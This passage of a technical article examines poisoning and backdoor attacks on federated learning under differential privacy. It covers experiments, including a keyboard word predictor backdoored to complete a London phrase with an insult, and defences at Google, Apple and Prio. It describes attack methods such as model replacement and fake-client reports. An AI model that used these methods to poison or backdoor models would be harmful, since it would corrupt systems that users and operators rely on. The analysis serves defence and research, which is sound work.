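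Researchers had known about this weakness of randomised response for years. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that no cleverer scheme avoids it. Their result covers every protocol in which each of $n$ users sends one message and gets nothing back. When $m$ users cheat, the error in estimating a share of yes answers is at least of the order of

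$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt n}+\frac{m}{\varepsilon n}$$

Robust statistics can't remove the second term, which is the attackers' share divided by $\varepsilon$. In the example, 48.0 per cent of the reports are yes, as they would be in an honest population where 10.5 per cent of the true answers are yes. The server can't tell the two cases apart, because the noise makes honest people's messages almost identical even when their answers differ.

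Averaging clipped gradients, the core of a federated training round, has the same minimum of $m/(\varepsilon n)$. When the attackers' share reaches roughly $\varepsilon$, no protocol can guarantee a useful average. The theorem covers only one such estimate, while real training repeats it over many rounds and sends the results back to clients. The same problem still arises in each round.

The shift can be larger when there are many possible answers. If each user reports one word from a dictionary of $d$ words, $m$ attackers among $n$ users can distort the estimated frequencies by about $m\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For 10,000 words and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, about 1 per cent of users would be enough to make the estimate worthless. The damage also depends on the protocol. In the simplest scheme, each user sends a randomised bit for every word, and attackers can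 do about $\sqrt d$ times more damage than the best protocols allow. Some of the vulnerable schemes are just as accurate as the best ones when everyone is honest, so an operator who compares them only on accuracy wouldn't notice the weakness.

Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, showed how attackers can exploit these protocols to promote items of their choice, such as a phishing page in a list of popular homepages. The attackers create fake users and know the protocol, since it runs on users' devices, but they know nothing about anyone's data. The researchers cite prices of 3 to 50 cents for a phone-verified Google account. When they added one fake user for every 20 genuine ones, ten randomly chosen items all entered the top 15 on each of three datasets.

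Each fake user sends the message that supports as many of the chosen items as possible. In the scheme with one bit per item, it sets all ten bits to 1. In one test this raised the ten items' estimated shares by 158 percentage points in total, which is impossible for real shares. Requiring the estimates to add up to 100 per cent reduced the gain to 46 points, and a filter for suspicious bit patterns reduced it almost to zero. In another scheme, each user sends a short code that stands for many items at once, and the attackers still gained 43 points when the server used both defences. Cao and colleagues prove that their attack gains more as $\varepsilon$ falls, and describe this as a fundamental trade-off between security and privacy.

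These problems arise mainly when privacy is strong. At an $\varepsilon$ of 8, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ is 1.0003, so liars gain almost nothing from the noise, but a single message then almost completely reveals the sender's true value.

### Backdoors with both kinds of noise

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) measured how both kinds of noise affect backdoors. One attacker took part in each of 300 rounds and used model replacement. On handwritten digits, the trigger was a single white pixel. On photographs, the attacker tried to make the model classify red cars as cats, and on tweets, to make it classify any containing "I feel great" as negative.

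The table shows how often the backdoor worked, then the model's ordinary accuracy. The stronger noise settings have an $\varepsilon$ between 1.9 and 3, and the weaker ones between 6 and 8.

| Defence | Digits | Photographs | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% / 92% | 90% / 84% | 95% / 80% |
| Clipping alone | 7% / 90% | 26% / no loss | 43% / no loss |
| Local noise, weaker | 47% / 82% | 43% / 79% | – |
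| Local noise, stronger | 10% / 62% | 10% / 67% | 20% / 58% |
| Central noise, weaker | 38% / 83% | 48% / 82% | – |
| Central noise, stronger | 6% / 78% | 8% / 78% | 15% / 55% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that both kinds of noise stop backdoors better than earlier defences. Their results on digits don't support this very well. Their summary compares noise with clipping at a limit of 5, which let the backdoor work 37 per cent of the time. Clipping alone at a limit of 3, also in the paper, reduced that to 7 per cent, about as low as central noise did, with a much smaller loss of accuracy. On the photographs, the weaker noise settings also did worse than clipping alone. Stronger noise helped on photographs and tweets, where the paper gives only one clipping limit, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 6 to 25 points.

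The word predictor, the model closest to a phone keyboard, was trained on posts by 51,548 Reddit users. The attacker wanted it to complete three phrases about London with chosen words, for example "people in London are" with "aggressive". These backdoors worked about 81 per cent of the time without a defence, 64 per cent with clipping, 48 per cent with local noise and 43 per cent with central noise. The model's accuracy on ordinary words fell from 19 per cent to 15 per cent with local noise and 16 per cent with central noise. It therefore lost roughly a fifth of its correct predictions with local noise and a sixth with central noise, though the researchers call this loss very small.

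These results for local noise depend on the attackers adding it too, and an attacker who has replaced the training program has no reason to do so. In another test on digits, with 30 attackers among 100 clients, the backdoor worked 97 per cent of the time without a defence and 35 per cent when every client added noise. When only the honest clients added it, the backdoor worked better than with no defence, and the model's ordinary accuracy still fell from 96 to 76 per cent. The honest clients had clipped their updates and added noise to them, so an attacker who did neither had more influence.

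In this study, local noise hides single examples within a client's data, while central noise hides whole clients, so an $\varepsilon$ of 3 doesn't mean the same thing in both. The group bound doesn't explain the central results either, because the $\varepsilon$ assumes that the server picks every client at random, but the experiment placed an attacker in every round.

### What the noise buys in privacy

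Clipping has little downside, so whether noise is worth adding depends on how much privacy it adds. Naseri and colleagues tested this with four clients and an attacker who tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The attacker can be the server or another client, and in these figures it interferes with training to learn more.

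| Defence | Photographs: accuracy | Attack by the server | Attack by a client | Shopping records: accuracy | Attack by the server | Attack by a client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91% | 75% | 84% | 82% | 68% |
| Clipping alone | 81% | – | 74% | 82% | – | 67% |
| Local noise (ε = 8.6) | 68% | 53% | 55% | 65% | 62% | 54% |
| Central noise (ε = 5.8) | 69% | – | 52% | 70% | – | 55% |

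Clipping barely affected the attack, while both kinds of noise brought its performance close to guessing. The noise worked even at values of $\varepsilon$ that give a very weak formal guarantee, since $e^{8.6}$ is more than 5,000. This is encouraging for defending against this attack, but it is weaker evidence about better attacks.

Neither kind of noise stopped attackers from learning a general property of a client's data, such as the race of the people in its photographs. With ten clients and an $\varepsilon$ of 4.7, central noise reduced the accuracy of the main model, which had to tell men from women, to 57 per cent. With an $\varepsilon$ of 8.1, the model's accuracy was 83 per cent, but the attack's score only fell from 87 to 85 per cent. Ten hospitals would face the same difficulty, because noise large enough to hide one hospital's contribution also obscures the contributions of the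 other nine.

### Ruining a model under local noise

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested attackers who want to make the model useless. They distinguish three levels of knowledge. The least informed attacker has only its own clients' data. The next also knows the total number of clients. The best informed attacker intercepts the noisy reports that honest clients send.

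The first attacker trains its clients in reverse to increase the model's errors. The second uses model replacement and estimates the honest reports by training normally on its own data. With two compromised clients out of 20, each sends ten times the bad model minus nine times that estimate.

The table shows the percentage of test examples the model got wrong when two of 20 clients were compromised and the server took a plain average. In the first protocol, clients add noise while they train. In the second, they replace each parameter with one of two permitted values, chosen partly at random.

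| Protocol and data | No attack | Own data only, keeps the noise | Own data only, skips the noise | Knows number of clients, keeps the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in training, digits | 5 | 85 | 89 | 89 |
| Noise in training, clothing | 22 | 56 | 55 | 90 |
| Noise in training, photographs | 37 | 61 | 90 | 90 |
| Two values, digits | 11 | 64 | 88 | 89 |
| Two values, clothing | 19 | 48 | 87 | 89 |
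| Two values, photographs | 22 | 54 | 52 | 86 |

Knowing the number of clients was enough to reduce every model to random guessing or close to it, without reading a single honest report.

The noise is not responsible for all of this. In the first protocol, the server put no limit on the size of a report, and without one a plain average fails against model replacement with or without privacy noise. Most of those runs also used an $\varepsilon$ of 13 or 85, and at those values the yes/no formula implies that the noise gives attackers practically no extra power. The two-value protocol gives better evidence of the noise's effect, because nobody can send an oversized report. Its two permitted values are further apart when $\varepsilon$ is lower. At the setting for digits, they span 2.8 times the normal range of a parameter, and an attacker can send the more harmful value while honest clients choose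 largely at random.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence about the noise. They varied $\varepsilon$ while holding the share of attackers fixed, and found that stronger privacy made the attacks more effective. At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.75, attackers who compromised 5 to 10 per cent of clients could mount a highly effective attack on the protocols that add noise during training, even when the server used Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean. Some of that damage may come from the noise itself. The two-value protocol trained normally at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.674 but failed to train at 0.673, so strong privacy had already left these systems close to failure.

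At the weaker privacy settings, the robust rules helped against attackers who couldn't see honest reports. With 15 per cent of clients compromised and noise in training, the best such attack on the clothing pictures raised the error from 22 to 31 per cent under Multi-Krum and to 39 per cent under a trimmed mean. Attackers who intercepted the reports pushed it above 50 per cent under the trimmed mean. Keeping reports secret in transit therefore limited the damage, and ordinary encryption between phone and server does that. The researchers call interception a practical assumption, which seems generous to the attacker. With only 20 clients, most of whom hold similar data, the results are also more relevant to a group of hospitals than to a phone network.

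### When noise hides attackers from robust rules

Medians, trimmed means and Krum exclude values outside the range of honest ones, and local noise widens that range. Suppose honest clients' values for a parameter lie between 0.9 and 1.1. An attacker who wants to pass as honest can report at most 1.1. If every client then adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, a report of 3 looks ordinary. If 10 per cent of clients report 3, the average of the plausible values shifts by 0.2, compared with 0.01 when they could report only 1.1.

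The problem grows with the size of the model. Noise with a standard deviation of $s$ in each of $d$ parameters has a total length of about $s\sqrt d$, but clipping keeps the honest gradient at the same length however many parameters there are. In the usual method, a client that trains on $b$ examples at a time clips each example's gradient to length $C$ and adds noise with $s=\sigma C/b$, where $\sigma$ sets the level of privacy. The ratio of noise to gradient is then at least

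$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt d}{b}$$

For 100 clients, ten of them dishonest, Krum's original guarantee holds only if this ratio is below about a twentieth. With a million parameters and a $\sigma$ of 0.8, one of the settings Wang's group used, each client would have to train on at least 16,000 examples at a time, whereas the phones in the earlier examples held 200 sentences each.

Rachid Guerraoui, Nirupam Gupta and colleagues analysed this conflict in their 2021 paper *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD: Do They Add Up?*, for a setting where clients add the noise themselves because they don't trust the server. They found that simply combining the standard privacy method with standard robust rules gives guarantees that get worse as the number of parameters grows, which makes training large models with both practically infeasible. This result concerns the conditions under which a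 proof works, and a rule can still perform acceptably when its proof no longer applies. But an operator who switches on local noise can't assume that a robust rule keeps its guarantee.

*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, a 2023 paper by Youssef Allouah and colleagues, proves that no method can entirely avoid the conflict. Any algorithm that tolerates a share of dishonest machines and keeps each honest machine's records private from everyone else, including the server, has a minimum error, and strengthening either protection raises it. In the yes/no survey, which is the simplest case, the attackers' contribution to the error is their share divided by $\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ to strengthen privacy while doubling the attackers' share quadruples that contribution.

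They also gave an algorithm that matches the minimum, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, and is affected much less by the number of parameters than the standard rules are. So part of the conflict that Guerraoui's group found came from the methods, and part is unavoidable. But the new algorithm can require a huge amount of computation. Its aggregation rule leaves out as many clients as might be dishonest and looks for the remaining group whose updates vary least in any direction. If ten of 100 clients might be dishonest, there are about 17 trillion groups to compare.

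### Central noise without a trusted server

The trade-off is milder if clients don't have to hide their data from the server on their own. Cheu and colleagues recommend two ways to arrange this. One is to make sure that devices add their noise correctly, for instance by attesting their software. In the survey example, if 1 per cent of respondents lie, this would reduce their effect from 10.5 points to 1. The other is to use cryptography to imitate a central system.

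With secure aggregation, each of 1,000 clients can add a thousandth of the variance that the server would have added, so the sum contains the right amount of noise. The server doesn't have to scale up a weak signal, so a false message gains no extra weight. If 1 per cent of clients leave out their noise, the total variance falls by 1 per cent. But the scheme still needs proof that each client's message is within a size limit, and it fails if the server has faked most of the clients in a round.

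*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and John Stephan, 2025) presents CafCor, an algorithm that keeps individual messages visible so that the server can still run a robust rule on them. Each pair of clients shares a random seed that nobody else knows and uses it to add noise that cancels in the sum, like the masks in secure aggregation but limited in size. The researchers prove that CafCor is much more accurate than local differential privacy and approaches the accuracy of a system with a trusted server, even if dishonest clients collude with the server. They confirmed this on standard benchmarks.

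The noise cancels completely only if the server keeps both clients in a pair, so each client the robust rule removes leaves some noise uncancelled. A dishonest client also knows the noise it shares with each honest one, so the more clients collude with the server, the less noise remains to hide the other clients' updates.

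## What is known from systems in use

Google has described how it trains the language models in its Gboard keyboard, including the protections it chose. In 2023, it used clipping, central noise and, for two models, secure aggregation. It has since built a system that moves the training from phones to protected hardware on its servers, which changes what an attacker who controls a phone can do.

### Gboard when phones did the training

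By 2023, Google had trained more than twenty Gboard models with differential privacy. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that each round combined updates from at least 6,500 phones, and that training took 430 to 3,600 rounds. Each model served one language and region, with an estimated 0.8 to 16.6 million phones. The models had 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, fewer than the 10 million in the word predictor used in early backdoor experiments, so that predictor was not too small to be realistic for a keyboard.

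The server took a plain average of clipped updates and added noise. In any one direction, the noise was roughly seven times as large as the largest contribution allowed from a single phone. That would mask one attacker's update in a round, but not the combined effect of a hundred attackers sending updates in the same direction.

Some of the limits depended on the phones' cooperation. In the published algorithm, each phone clips its own update before sending it. Each phone also runs a timer that keeps it from taking part again for a few days. An attacker who has replaced the training program can ignore both. Xu and colleagues say their privacy guarantee holds for "well-behaved clients". The bound on what a few dishonest clients can achieve doesn't cover a client that skips the clipping.

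For the two models with secure aggregation, the server couldn't check an update's length. The protocol's numbers wrap around at the largest total that the round's phones could produce if they all stayed within the limits, so a false update from a single phone couldn't push the sum past that total but could push it most of the way. For the other models, the server could have clipped the updates again itself.

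The privacy noise gave little formal protection against manipulation. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 Google had launched more than thirty Gboard models with an $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69. Even if the server had clipped the phones' updates, an $\varepsilon$ of 13.69 would allow one dishonest phone to make an outcome almost 900,000 times as likely. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.994 would meaningfully limit the influence of one phone, but not of ten acting together.

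Google considered attacks from participating phones when it designed the system. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Keith Bonawitz and colleagues, 2019) explains that Google wanted phones to take part anonymously, so it couldn't check users' identities. It used Android's attestation service to admit only genuine devices and apps, which the paper says gave some protection against poisoning. The paper also names a threat it leaves unsolved, in which someone uses a large collection of genuine, unmodified phones to steer the model.

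### Apple's system

In *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), Eichner, Ramage and colleagues at Google say that Apple's federated learning system encrypts updates with new keys each round, combines them in memory and applies differential privacy. They add that Apple had not published the phone or server code, so outsiders can't check how the system handles a false update.

In *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*, Apple researchers Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018) argue that ordinary local privacy may be too strict for training large models. They propose adding less noise than privacy theory usually recommends, by using a large $\varepsilon$, and designing the noise to stop an attacker from reconstructing someone's data. This should also help protect the model from manipulation, because local noise magnifies the effect of false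 updates mainly when $\varepsilon$ is small. However, it doesn't stop a phone from sending a false update.

Apple has also worked on collecting data without relying on local noise. In 2023, Kunal Talwar and colleagues at Apple proposed a design that splits each phone's contribution between servers and adds systems for anonymising and authenticating phones. Because a server can't read the contributions, it needs authentication to check that they came from real phones.

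### Two servers that check hidden reports

In 2017, Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published Prio, a method for collecting statistics without seeing anyone's answer. Each phone splits its answer into two or more random-looking parts and sends each part to a different server.

Suppose yes is 1, no is 0, and sums wrap around to 0 at 101. A phone whose answer is yes might send 37 to server A and 65 to server B, which add up to 102 and wrap to 1. Another phone, whose answer is no, might send 58 and 43, which add up to 101 and wrap to 0. Server A's total is 95, and server B's is 108, which wraps to 7. Adding 95 and 7 gives 102, which wraps to 1, so the servers learn that one person said yes but not which one.

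Without a check, a phone could split the number 50 in the same way and count as 50 people. Prio therefore requires each phone to prove that its hidden answer $x$ satisfies

$$x(x-1)=0$$

which is true only of 0 and 1. The phone splits the proof between the servers too. The servers exchange a few short messages that show whether the condition holds, and they discard the report if it doesn't.

This prevents a false report from shifting the result more than an honest one could. In the earlier survey example, the liars would shift the result by 1 percentage point instead of 10.5. But the servers can't detect a lie if it is a valid answer, and someone with 10,000 fake phones can have 10,000 answers counted.

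Apple and Google used Prio during the Covid-19 pandemic to collect statistics, such as how many people had received a warning, from phones with exposure-notification apps. The non-profit Internet Security Research Group and the US National Cancer Institute ran the servers. Mozilla began testing Prio for Firefox usage statistics in 2018 and later arranged for the same non-profit to run one of the servers.

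Prio keeps answers private as long as at least one server is honest, but the totals are reliable only if all the servers are honest. The method suits counts and yes/no questions, where valid answers are easy to define. For a model update with millions of parameters, the obvious condition is a limit on size, but a harmful update can stay within that limit.

### An enclave that reads what the operator can't

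An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor can sign a statement of exactly which program is running inside. In the design by Eichner and colleagues, a contribution goes through four steps:

1. The phone receives a policy that lists the programs allowed to process its data. It also receives a signed statement about the enclave that holds the decryption keys.
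2. It checks both, encrypts its contribution and uploads it.
3. The key-holding enclave releases the key only to another enclave running a program on the list.
4. That program reads the individual contributions, combines them and releases only the result, usually with privacy noise.

The program can limit each contribution after decrypting it, so the system no longer relies on the phone to do so honestly. One example in the paper counts purchases by colour and type of food. The program lets each phone contribute to at most two combinations of colour and type and counts at most three weekday purchases in each, so a phone that reports a million purchases adds no more than six. These limits are meant to keep the noise small, but they also restrict how much a false report can add to the totals.

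This arrangement also protects a user's privacy when the operator surrounds them with fake clients. The enclave adds noise that doesn't depend on the other clients, so the privacy guarantee holds even if all of them are fake. Eichner and colleagues call this protection against Sybil attacks, but it doesn't protect the model from an attacker who uses fake phones.

Meta also uses enclaves. Its *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a system in which each phone checks that the program in the enclave matches a published fingerprint before sending any data.

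### Gboard without training on the phone

In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed a new definition of federated learning, under which data may leave the phone if users control which programs may use it. Google's latest keyboard system fits only this broader definition. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that phones now upload encrypted training data, and enclaves on Google's servers do all the training.

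The program that turns text into an update now runs where an attacker can't replace it, so an attacker who controls a phone can no longer send an update built for a particular effect. This removes one of the main advantages that federated learning gave attackers. They can still upload false text, but bad data did far less damage than false updates in the experiments by Fang and colleagues.

The new system also spreads participation more evenly across phones. In the old system, phones that were often available, or available at unpopular times, were more likely to take part, which favoured an attacker who kept phones plugged in all day. When Google trained a Japanese model with the old system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during 38 days, but only 8.5 million contributed. With enclaves, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

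Both versions trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 places for phones per round, or 19.5 million places in total, so each upload in the new system fills one or two places. If 0.01 per cent of the uploads came from compromised phones, 1,780 phones would fill about 1,950 places. With each update clipped to length $C$, their combined push over all of training would be at most about $0.3C$. This limit is the same as in the earlier example with a million clients, but the enclave can now enforce the clipping on which the limit depends.

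An enclave could also restore some of the checks that operators lost when data stayed on phones. It could compare uploads, detect that 4,000 phones contain the same sentence, or take the median of the individual updates. Daly and colleagues describe no such check and don't discuss dishonest phones in Google's own system.

A filter that compares different people's data would have to be part of the program that Google publishes so that outsiders can verify the privacy guarantee. Attackers could then read the filter and design their uploads to pass it. Google can keep a filter secret if the filter examines each person's data separately, and it can load settings such as thresholds at run time.

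The table summarises what each arrangement does about a dishonest phone.

| System | Who can read one phone's contribution | Who limits its size | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard in 2023, most models | The server | The phone | An oversized update, unless the server clips again |
| Gboard in 2023, with secure aggregation | Nobody | The phone | An oversized update |
| Prio | Nobody, unless the servers collude | The servers, using a proof | A valid but false answer |
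| Gboard with enclaves | The approved programs | The program in the enclave | False text |

### Trusting the hardware

Users of an enclave system must trust the chip's maker and the published code. Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy fails only if the hardware's protections fail and someone on the operator's side exploits the failure. But they exclude physical attacks, processor flaws and side channels, which are clues such as timing or patterns of memory use. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current enclaves have known security limitations.

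Researchers have broken this kind of hardware several times:

- Foreshadow (2018) extracted the keys that Intel's SGX enclaves use to sign statements about themselves. With those keys, an attacker could pass off any program as a genuine enclave.
- BadRAM (2024) defeated protections in AMD's SEV-SNP, which Google's design uses, with about $10 of equipment that made a memory module misreport its size. AMD issued a fix.
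- TEE.fail (2025) used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between processor and memory. It extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD servers, in some cases including the keys for signing statements.

Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks partly because they require "a very high degree of sophistication". The last two examples suggest that the equipment, at least, is now cheap. An attacker still needs access to the server, which the owner of a data centre already has.

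These failures threaten privacy more than integrity. Breaking into a server's memory doesn't help someone who controls only a few phones, and the program still clips their contributions. But privacy would suffer more than before, because a broken enclave would expose what people typed instead of updates calculated from it. Google limits the damage by letting the decryption keys expire, for example after 30 days, although it calls enforcement of this limit "best-effort".

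### Real phones that send false signals

Attestation of phones makes fake clients more expensive. The attacker in the earlier example, who ran 111,000 emulated phones on rented PCs, would need that many real phones, which would cost about $2.8 million at $25 each. But people have extracted attestation keys from some Android phones and used them to make modified devices look genuine until Google revoked the keys.

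Even perfect attestation of a phone would not show that it ran the right training program on genuine data. Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that verifying work done on clients can be difficult, and set mutual attestation of phones and servers as a goal. The hardware for attestation is more common in organisations. Intel's OpenFL, a system for training across institutions, can run the training program in an enclave at each hospital. The server can then verify the program before it accepts an update, but a hospital could still feed the program false records.

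In 2016, Gang Wang and colleagues showed that Waze, a navigation app that learns from phones, accepted reports from simulated vehicles. A single simulated device could report false congestion and accidents, and Waze then rerouted real drivers. The researchers could also create large numbers of these vehicles and use them to follow real users' movements, so the same method threatened both the integrity of Waze's data and its users' privacy. The case is only an analogy, since it did not involve federated learning.

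In February 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video in which he pulled a handcart with 99 second-hand smartphones along nearly empty streets, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. Device checks might have stopped the simulated vehicles, but they would not have stopped Weckert, because all his phones were genuine and reported their true position and speed. This is close to the threat that Bonawitz and colleagues had left unsolved the year before.

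The 99 phones were a tiny share of all phones using Google Maps, but they were the great majority on those streets. An attacker who plants a backdoor on a rare phrase exploits the same weakness, because they need to outnumber only the people who supply data about that phrase. The comparison is limited because a traffic map has to react within minutes to a few phones in one place, while a keyboard model averages updates from thousands of phones in each round and is tested before release. But Google Maps could examine individual phones' movements, while a server using secure aggregation can't examine individual phones' updates.

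### Whether an operator would notice

Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 paper on training Gboard reports a poisoning attack. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because both papers are about privacy and performance, and a company has little reason to publicise an attack that did no visible harm.

The operator might not know either. Google tested an English model from its new system on groups of 3.5 million phones and measured how fast people typed and how often they changed the keyboard's suggestions. Such a test should reveal a model that has become much worse, but probably not a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase or a small loss of accuracy.

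Hidden updates also make it hard to investigate problems afterwards. If a keyboard began to complete a politician's name with an insult, the operator would want to know which phones had taught it to do so. Under secure aggregation, the operator has only sums of the updates. With enclaves, only the programs on the original list can open the uploads, so the operator can't write a new one to search old uploads for the insult. It would have to add a check before collecting the data, and that check would have to report its findings without identifying anyone.

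### What official advice leaves out

British advice on federated learning has focused on privacy. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, contributed to a joint British and American series with the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024). According to UKAuthority's *ICO provides considerations for use of federated learning*, the regulator recommends that developers first assess the risks to people's data. If they find a risk, they should combine federated learning with other tools, such as secure computation or differential privacy. They should then run a "motivated intruder" test, which checks whether a determined outsider could identify someone. None of these steps would show whether a participant can corrupt the model. The regulator's guidance page, *Federated learning*, is under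 review because of changes in British data protection law.

In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST warns that determined attackers can get past robust aggregation rules meant to stop poisoning. It says that clipping and differential privacy offer only partial protection and usually reduce accuracy.

The June 2025 report by the Spanish and European data protection authorities (AEPD and EDPS) covers manipulation and privacy in separate sections. In the section on integrity, they say that operators can usually reduce data poisoning by checking the updates from individual devices for statistical anomalies. This is optimistic, since several attacks succeed with updates that look normal. The next section, on confidentiality, recommends secure computation and secure aggregation, which it describes as working on encrypted parameters "without ever revealing the parameters".

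The report does not mention that its two recommendations can conflict. An operator who used ordinary secure aggregation to follow the second would have no individual updates to analyse, which the first requires. AEPD and EDPS warn that no privacy tool is a "silver bullet", and the report states that it is not an EDPS policy position. It also lists enclaves among its confidentiality safeguards. An operator could follow both recommendations by searching for anomalies inside an enclave, but the report does not suggest this.
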